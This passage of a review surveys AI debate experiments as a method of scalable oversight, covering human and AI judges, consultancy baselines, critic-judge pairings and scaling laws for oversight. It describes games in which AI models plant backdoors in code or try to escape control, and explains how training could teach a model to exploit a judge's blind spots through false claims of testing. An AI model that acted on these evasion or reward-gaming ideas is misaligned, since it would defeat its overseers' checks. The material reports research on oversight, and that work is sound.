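| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Debate between people was the only format in which judges scored better than they would have by immediately reporting 50% confidence. In consultancy with a person, judges were right 74% of the time, but confident mistakes and the penalty for long sessions cancelled the benefit.

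The ten-point difference in accuracy between the two human formats is only just significant (p = 0.04). The test also treats the sessions as independent, although the same few people took part in many of them. The team added consultancy about four months after it began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over that time. Michael and colleagues ran partial checks for these problems, but a new experiment that randomly assigned people to formats would give stronger evidence.

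Consultants misled judges largely by leaving out evidence. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts the judge never obtained the key evidence from them. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. The 24 wrong verdicts in debates had other causes, often more than one. In 11 of them the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in nine the judge overlooked a clear argument. In eight, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply.

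With GPT-4 as the speaker, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues infer that debate becomes more useful as the speakers grow more skilled, while consultancy becomes less useful. They compared only two kinds of speaker, which is weak evidence for a trend, but later work with AI judges found the same pattern.

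### Why the results differed from the earlier studies

Parrish's debates allowed at most one reply. In the 2023 experiment, the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied could never be sure of having the last word. Judges could also question the debaters. Michael and colleagues also suggest that Parrish's judges may have learned so much from 90 seconds with the story that they paid little attention to the arguments, whereas judges who cannot see the story have to rely on them.

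The two studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether debate helps someone who can already skim the text, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two speakers are better than one who is wrong half the time. Debate could easily be better than a single unreliable speaker without helping someone who can skim the text.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on which of these changes mattered. Its debates were between AI models and all lasted three rounds. Human judges either could comment and ask questions after each round or only read the finished transcript. They were equally accurate in both versions, and more accurate than with consultancy. Debate can therefore succeed with a fixed length and without questions from the judge. This makes the hidden story the most likely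 explanation for the change, although three rounds also gave debaters more opportunity to reply than they had in Parrish's debates.

### Debates between AI models

The debaters in this experiment were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. As before, the judge could not see the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each transcript could contain up to 900 words, whether it had one speaker or two.

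Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a paid platform and kept 21 as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. After five weeks of practice, each judge received 47 questions, and the final test produced 953 judgements. The researchers also ran the experiment with AI judges, and measured how well people and models did when they saw only the question and the two answers.

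| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

People who had read a debate were almost as accurate as people who had read the story. The difference between debate and consultancy was clear when judges only read transcripts (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The GPT-4 debates of 2023 had shown no such difference. Khan's debaters used a newer model and had their arguments selected from 16 drafts, but the two experiments also differed in their judges and rules. Stronger arguments are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the different results.

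Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In the version with finished transcripts, they gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the remaining answers must have been right. A developer could accept only confident verdicts as training data and send the rest for a second review.

When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer had argued badly, most often by choosing poor quotations. In consultancy, it was usually because the judge had failed to get important quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Both findings match those from the debates between people.

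### The effect of more persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also asked what happens as debaters become better at winning. They did this with AI judges, in a tournament of 20 debaters built from four language models. Some picked the best of several drafts, and some revised their arguments after criticism. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use. A debater whose rating is D points higher than its opponent's should win with probability

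1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. When two copies of a model debate each other, the judge's accuracy is the probability that the right side wins, which depends on D, the first rating minus the second. A difference of 100 points corresponds to an accuracy of 64%, and one of 200 points to 76%. If a debater becomes more persuasive by the same amount on both sides, D and the judge's accuracy stay the same.

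In the tournament, the more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it argued for the right answer, and the more often the judge was correct. Khan and colleagues take this as weak evidence for the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Consultancy went the other way. Let c be how often the judge believes a consultant with the right answer and w how often it believes one with the wrong answer. With each equally common, the judge's accuracy is

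½(c + 1 − w).

Suppose that selecting among more drafts raises c from 80% to 85% and w from 40% to 55%. Both consultants become more persuasive, but accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. Khan and colleagues found this kind of change, in which consultants with wrong answers gained more from selection. They suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room for improvement at defending wrong ones.

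The paper's title is broader than its experiment. People judged only the most persuasive set-up, so the trend rests on AI judges and one reading test. Choosing among drafts also puts much weaker pressure on a debater than training, which could teach it tricks that never appear in 16 drafts. All the debaters had been through RLHF, which encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate might work less well with models inclined to deceive.

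### Judges who already have an opinion

The debates in the 2023 experiment were about obscure science fiction stories, so judges were unlikely to have strong views beforehand. In 91% of debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. Real supervisors often start with a firm opinion, and Michael and colleagues listed this among the conditions they had not tested.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. People with mainstream views can also misjudge claims. For example, someone who believes that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

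Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then read and took part in three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI speakers had reference sources for each claim, but the judges saw only what the speakers cited. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
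|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures are the differences between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy. Compared with their initial accuracy, both groups gained seven points from debate. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. That difference could be due to chance, since a test of whether the advantage of debate depended on prior views was not significant (p = 0.13).

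The second speaker helped mainly by protecting judges who were already right. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer changed the judge's mind in about half of the 140 sessions where the judge disagreed with them. Consultants arguing for the right answer did so in about three-quarters of 83 such sessions. Judges were therefore somewhat sensitive to the truth even with one consultant, but not enough to make up for how often the consultant was wrong.

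The published counts also show how much depends on assigning wrong answers to half the consultants. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant had the right answer and in 37% when it had the wrong one. If the consultant instead chose its own answer and was right a share q of the time, the judge's accuracy at the same rates would be

0.37 + 0.47q.

When q is about 0.7, this reaches the 70% that judges achieved with debate. If an adviser were right more often than that, these judges would have done better with it than with a debate, as long as people responded to its arguments in the same way. Rahman's team did not test open consultancy, so the experiment does not show whether judges would do better with debate than with an ordinary assistant.

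Debate also improved calibration, which was poor after consultancy. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. It was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and may not all have meant it as a probability, but those who talked to one adviser were clearly far too confident.

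The team repeated the sessions with AI judges. GPT-4o judges with no special instructions were right 69.8% of the time after debate, almost the same rate as people. Those told to play a person with a participant's background and opinions reached 78.5% when the debaters were told about that role. GPT-4o's training data may have included many of the facts, so this higher score may not reflect better judging.

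### Unfamiliar questions about science

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on subjects that people know little about. They recruited 507 participants online, and each judged one session on one of ten subjects, such as quantum computers, images of black holes or supersonic aircraft. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges were at a disadvantage only because they knew less than the model, and the researchers instructed them not to look anything up. The researchers did not hide a text from the judges, and the debaters had no verified quotations.

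In one question, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that it had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights were not viable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The second replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. Judges can settle this at once if they have heard of Concorde, but otherwise they must decide which debater to believe.

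Carro and colleagues first asked each person about the general subject, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. They kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, because a wrong belief made the false statement more attractive. People then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). Among the 80 people with a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence increased in both groups, but it increased more in the consultant group, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

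Roughly a quarter of the debate group's 16-point gain in accuracy could come from its low starting point. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the opposite. If the same 23 people had switched regardless of which answer was correct, about 13 or 14 would still have moved to the right answer, because more of the group had started out wrong. That would have raised accuracy by about four points.

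An accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. With 53 right answers from 92 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 68%. Two other groups provide more evidence, because they also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it.

| Group | People | Before | After debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
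| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Across the three groups combined, accuracy started close to 50% and rose by ten points. The interval for final accuracy is about 53% to 64%, which is above chance. The ten-point gain is a better estimate of what debate achieved than the 16-point gain in the main group.

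The advantage over consultancy is less certain. A significant change in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. Final accuracy was about ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, but with only 80 people in the consultancy group, the interval for the difference is roughly −2 to 22 points.

Debate helped people with a wrong general belief the most. In the main group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so they still chose the wrong statement more often than not. Accuracy among people with a correct belief rose from 62% to 70%.

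To test whether what people learned from a debate helped them judge other statements, another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question on a different one within the same subject. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but the 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted the majority's answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. With more weight on confident members' answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure in the human experiments.

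The voters were the people in the debate groups above, so this is a new analysis, not a new experiment. The result is about what the jury theorem predicts. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence beat a simple majority in only two of the 72 groups.

Group discussion did not improve accuracy further. Unlike voting, which kept each person's judgement separate, it mostly made people surer of what they already thought. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to contribute. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due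 to chance.

### The same debates with AI judges

AI judges responded differently to these debates. Without instructions about what to believe, the larger models already answered mostly correctly before the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a nearly significant drop. Three other large models changed little. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and much of that drop came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second.

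To imitate people with misconceptions, the researchers told some AI judges to hold a wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. People with real misconceptions improved by 24 points in the main group. The comparison is not quite fair, because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have been following the first of these instructions.

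Panels of AI judges did not reproduce the gains from human voting. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during discussion, and a panel of seven copies did no better than the panel of three. Discussion helped only in a varied panel, where seven judges drawn from different models and assigned different backgrounds improved from 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of identical models, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

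### How much hidden evidence explains

The human experiments with positive results differ in what the judge lacked. The table compares judges' accuracy without help, with a consultant assigned to a side, and with a debate. The figure without help comes from the judges' initial probabilities in Michael's experiment, and is their accuracy before the debate in the last two experiments.

| Experiment | What put the judge at a disadvantage | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
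|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, debates between people | Could not see the story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Could not see the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Did not have the AI speakers' sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, three debate groups | Knew little about the subject | 48% | 49% | 59% |

The gains over no help seem to have been so large in the first two experiments because the judges could not see the story. Debate raised accuracy by about 30 points in those experiments, but by only seven to ten in the other two. Consultancy helped only when the story was hidden. It then raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points, even though the adviser was wrong half the time, because the adviser had to quote from the text to make its case.

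Debate had an advantage of about ten points over consultancy in every experiment, though the last result was uncertain. The benefit of a second speaker therefore does not seem to depend on a hidden text. Michael's results support this, since judges did better with debate even though debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did (3.5% compared with 5.8%). In debate, an opponent was free to challenge the evidence. But consultants in every experiment had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which favours debate.

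Khan and colleagues do not expect their result to hold without verified quotations. If the judge can neither see the story nor check a quotation, a debater with the wrong answer can invent a different plot. They had first tried debate with AI judges on tests where nothing was hidden, and it did not improve accuracy. This was partly because models assigned a wrong answer tended to concede. Kenton's 2024 experiments with AI judges also found no consistent benefit on such tasks.

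Experimenters could separate the value of evidence from the value of argument by giving some judges only the passages that both sides quoted. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters* applies this idea to choosing questions, on the grounds that a question is too easy if a judge who has all the cited sources can consistently find the right answer. None of the four experiments in the table included a group of people who saw only the quotations.

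Carro's experiment comes closest to testing debate without hidden evidence, but its judges still mainly lacked facts. For example, someone who learns that Concorde carried passengers needs no help reasoning from there. The researchers suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. OpenAI's physics trials depended more on reasoning, and researchers first encountered obfuscated arguments in those trials.

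## Experiments in which AI models act as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive. Khan's team collected 953 human judgements, while Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for their 2024 experiment. Researchers therefore often have a weaker AI model judge stronger ones, hoping that the gap between the models resembles the gap between people and future AI systems.

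An AI judge may not make the mistakes that a person would. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate improved people's judgements but had mixed effects on AI judges. Experiments without human judges can't show whether people can follow the arguments of a system far more capable than they are. AI judges also matter for their own sake, because in RLAIF an AI model sets the reward. For that purpose, it is enough to know whether debate makes the model more accurate.

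### A judge that sees a few pixels

In 2018 language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and it saw only four or six pixels of each image. Two players saw the whole image. One claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and the winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated more likely.

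| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate in which any wrong guess counts for the liar | Debate in which the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns show why the 2018 proposal forbids debaters to switch answers. If the liar must commit to a wrong digit at the start, such as 8, the honest player needs only pixels that distinguish the true digit from an 8. When the liar is free to switch, the same small number of pixels has to rule out all nine wrong digits.

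The game is a weak model of debate about hard questions. The pixels are always genuine, like the verified quotations in a hidden-text task, so the liar can select misleading evidence but cannot invent any. The players make no arguments, and the judge lacks information rather than skill. The judge had also learned from thousands of correctly labelled digits, but no such labels exist for questions that nobody can check. The players were unusual too, since they were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to score them.

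Small details of the rules also mattered. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not point to the empty space that would rule out an 8. When players lied successfully, they had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test with language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strength judged them on nine tasks, with 128 two-option questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In five others, nothing was hidden, and the questions covered school mathematics, logic, exam subjects, common misconceptions and very difficult science. The science questions were also used in one of the first three tasks, with an expert's explanation as the hidden text. The ninth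 task used questions about images.

Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on all types of task. The harder comparison is with the same judge answering alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
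| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton's team considers the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Debate helped the middle two little or not at all, compared with judging alone, when nothing was hidden from them. On those tasks, debate therefore beat consultancy mostly because the consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, made the judges less accurate than they were alone.

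On tasks that normally hid a text from the judge, all four judges did better when they could read the text than when they read a debate about it. The arguments may also have contributed less than the quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan's experiment, AI judges that saw only the quotations did better than those that also saw the arguments.

The team read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

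Most attempts to improve the debates had little effect. Judges did no better when debates had three rounds instead of one, when debaters used the most persuasive of four drafts instead of writing just one, or when the judges were given six worked examples of judging. Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. The researchers suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. They also suggest that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models, because developers train them mainly to answer questions, and that some extra training might help.

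More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on tasks where the judge could not see the text being debated, but made little difference on other tasks. In Khan's tournament, the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the debater's skill. Kenton's team also found this advantage, but it did not clearly grow with skill.

### When the speaker chooses its answer

Open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer it argues for, is a more realistic comparison for debate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right answer on 88% of the questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images. Judges in open consultancy were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. In open debate, where a second debater had to oppose the choice, judges rejected far more of the wrong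 answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose 84 of 100 answers are right. A judge in open consultancy might accept 80 of the right answers and 14 of the 16 wrong ones, while a judge in open debate might accept 73 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Both judges are correct 82 times. But if accepted answers earn a reward, 15% of the rewards go to wrong answers in consultancy and 9% in debate.

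On tasks where the judge could not see the source text, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate. On the other tasks, the two methods were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Which method is preferable therefore depends on how much more harm it does to reward a mistake than to leave a success unrewarded.

These results come from sorting existing transcripts. The researchers kept the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. No speaker chose its answer, so they could not observe whether a model that is free to choose would prefer an answer that is easy to defend over one it considers right.

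### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues did not assign answers to the debaters. In their proposer-critic debates, the judge saw the whole problem and labeled the proposer's solution right or wrong. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid.

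Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a judge can score well by accepting everything when most solutions are right. The researchers therefore used macro-F1. For each label, "right" and "wrong", F1 is

2h/(2h + a + m),

where h is the number of answers that correctly received the label, a the number that received it by mistake, and m the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

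Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. Another judge accepts 72 of the right solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 84%, but its F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.60, so its macro-F1 is 0.75.

The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, on a 100-point scale. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

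| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

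With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the paper gives a range of 7 to 16. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which made it reject good solutions when there was no critic. This lowered the baseline score and accounted for roughly half of the original gain. The two small changes at the bottom of the table could be due to chance.

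In the three pairings that improved, the main benefit was that judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejecting correct ones about as often as before. The Gemini result is the most encouraging for scalable oversight because the critic helped Gemini 3 Flash reject wrong solutions even though Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

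### Two conditions on the critic and the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of simply summarising them as testimony. Both conditions held for the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had commented.

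Being better at checking solutions than at producing them is not enough to make a model a useful critic. All five debater models were better at checking, but the critics from two of them did not help their judges.

In all five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results cannot show whether both are necessary. To test the first condition more directly, the researchers gave the transcripts of the programming debates from the first pairing to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the debaters. With consultancy, the new judge's macro-F1 was 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the smaller judge. With debate, it was 0.837, compared with 0.833. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14 points to about three when the judge was as capable as the critic.

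The first condition can be read as close to a restatement of the result. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own, and a judge that ends up about as accurate as the critic can gain only if the critic was better to begin with. The similar scores also mean that a developer could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic and leaving out the judge. A separate judge is worth having mainly when the critic might mislead, and these critics had no incentive to do so.

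Debate beyond the critic's opening statement did not help either. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the solution and that statement reached the same verdict as one who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference for the first pairing and lowered the score for the last, which suggests that the critic's benefit did not come just from extra computation.

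An answer followed by one objection can address only a small subset of the problems that the 2018 theorem covers. Elasky's results are therefore good evidence for the value of a single critique, but they do not show debaters narrowing a dispute over many rounds.

### What the June 2026 update changed

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on competition mathematics, bringing the total to eight. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight. The new macro-F1 scores also include the judge's results when it saw only the solution.

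| Debaters / judge, mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Single critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In all three rows, letting the proposer defend its solution made the judge worse. The researchers read transcripts and found that the defence led judges to agree with wrong solutions. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by six points but did no better than showing the judge the bare solution, so a developer would get equally good labels with less computation by not letting the proposer argue. On the programming problems and puzzles, however, the three successful pairings beat the bare solution by 15 to 19 points.

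The update also casts more doubt on how judges use criticism. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of answers it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, although its instructions told it to verify the solution itself. The 98% rate of checking in the first table doesn't rule this out, because a judge can write out a check and still be led by the critic, and the sample in that table included only correct verdicts. However, the drop in recall overstates the critic's influence, because critics tend to be wrong about the hardest problems, where any judge would do worse.

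Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, raised two objections in the discussion below the update. One was that macro-F1 favours a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. The researchers calculated that if the judges had guessed at random at their actual acceptance rates, debate would have had an advantage of only about one point in the first programming pairing. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pairing and by about 11 for each of the two puzzle pairings, so the objection casts more doubt on the size of the gains than on whether there were any.

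He also objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an opponent, so the method amounts to a more elaborate grader. Elasky's team accepted that its debates were not adversarial. This made the comparison with open consultancy fairer, but the experiment did not test the situation debate was meant for, in which each speaker wants to win and one may be lying.

### Oversight across a widening gap

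In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set AI models against each other in four games and measured how often the weaker side succeeds as the gap in ability between the two sides grows. In one game, the overseer judges a debate. In the others, it has to find the hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, spot a backdoor that another model has put into a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis.

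The researchers gave each model several Elo ratings, the measure that Khan's team used for debaters. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win ten games out of eleven. Each model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The researchers also used wins and losses in each game to calculate separate ratings for how good the model was at overseeing and at evading oversight. A 400-point lead in general rating may correspond to a much larger or smaller lead in a particular game, so they fitted lines to measure how the ratings were related.

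On most of the debate tasks, models with greater general ability were better judges but no better at misleading judges when they acted as debaters. The lack of improvement in misleading judges is what would happen if greater ability helped both sides of a debate equally. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

Engels and colleagues then calculated the chances of successfully overseeing a much stronger model in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if three stages each have a 90% chance of success, the whole process succeeds only 73% of the time. Even with the best number of stages, the estimated success rate for a model 400 points above the overseer was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the simulated crisis. The rates were lower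 still for stronger models.

At a gap of 400 points, debate was barely better than guessing. Its success rate looks much higher than those of the other games only because its judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. A random player almost never wins the other games.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the 400-point estimates extrapolate beyond the data, and each debate task had just 20 questions. Still, the result is compatible with Elasky's. A critic can help a judge more when the judge knows less, but a judge who knows too little can't tell whether to believe the critic, as happened with Gemma 7B in 2024. Debate can therefore improve a judge's accuracy most at a gap where the judge still makes many mistakes.

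### Why fixed models say little about trained ones

None of the language models in these experiments learned from the judges' verdicts. When models do learn from verdicts, a judge's rare errors can become common.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of wrong answers when the model claims to have tested them on every possible input, and 10% otherwise. If a model that hasn't been trained to win the judge's approval makes that claim in one wrong answer out of 100, the judge accepts 10.7% of wrong answers overall, so the weakness would barely affect an experiment's results. Rewarding a model for each accepted answer would encourage it to make the claim every time, and the rate could then rise towards 80%. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts, as Kenton and colleagues did, would seldom reveal a trick that appears once in 100 answers.

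Kenton's team also shares Khan's concern that RLHF may have made the debaters unusually poor at defending wrong answers.

Training could make debate more useful than these experiments suggest. Debaters who are rewarded for exposing each other's mistakes might learn to use the later rounds, which made no difference here. Elasky and colleagues limit their finding about rebuttals to models that do not train on the result.

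The critics' behaviour is just as likely to change. When Elasky's critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented faults in right ones, so the judges could safely take an objection seriously. The zero-sum rewards that Kenton's team used for training in 2026 give the critic a reason to invent faults, and a judge who has learned to trust objections would be easy to exploit. Elasky's team recommends testing whether the critic is better than the judge before using debate to set rewards. Developers would have to repeat that test throughout training, because training would change the critic.

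## Training assistants through dialogue

Developers trained models on conversations long before anyone tried to train them on debates. The first systems learned from a teacher's replies to their answers. Later assistants learned from ratings of single messages, which made them more helpful but gave them little incentive to ask questions or express uncertainty.

### Learning from a teacher's replies

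Most early dialogue systems learned by imitating recorded conversations. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, tested whether a model could learn from a teacher's reactions instead. The model read very short stories in which people move between rooms, then answered questions such as "Where is Mary?" In some of the ten versions of the task, the teacher only confirmed or rejected the answer, and in others it added the correct answer, a hint or a relevant fact. Weston repeated the tests with roughly 96,000 questions about films.

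One training method, reward-based imitation, trained the model to repeat answers that had earned a reward. Another, forward prediction, used no rewards and trained the model to predict what the teacher would say next. The model can't reliably predict whether the teacher will say "yes" or "no" unless it has worked out the right answer, so it learned to answer questions as a by-product.

When the teacher gave feedback only in words, forward prediction reached 98% to 100% accuracy on the stories. Reward-based imitation stayed between 20% and 29% because it had no rewarded answers to copy. Forward prediction needed varied mistakes to learn from, however. With a teacher that only confirmed or rejected answers, the accuracy of forward prediction fell from 93% to 68% when about half of the wrong answers in the training transcripts were "bathroom".

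Weston then joined Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) on *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, in which a model could ask the teacher something before it answered. The film questions contained misspellings such as "movvie", or the model's database lacked a fact it needed. In one experiment the model had to learn when to ask. It earned 1 point for a right final answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, and each question cost it c points. If asking raises the chance of a right answer from p to s, it pays only when

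2(s − p) > c.

With a penalty of 0.5, a question is worth asking only if it raises accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The models behaved roughly as the formula implies. As the penalty rose, those that already had good information were the first to stop asking questions.

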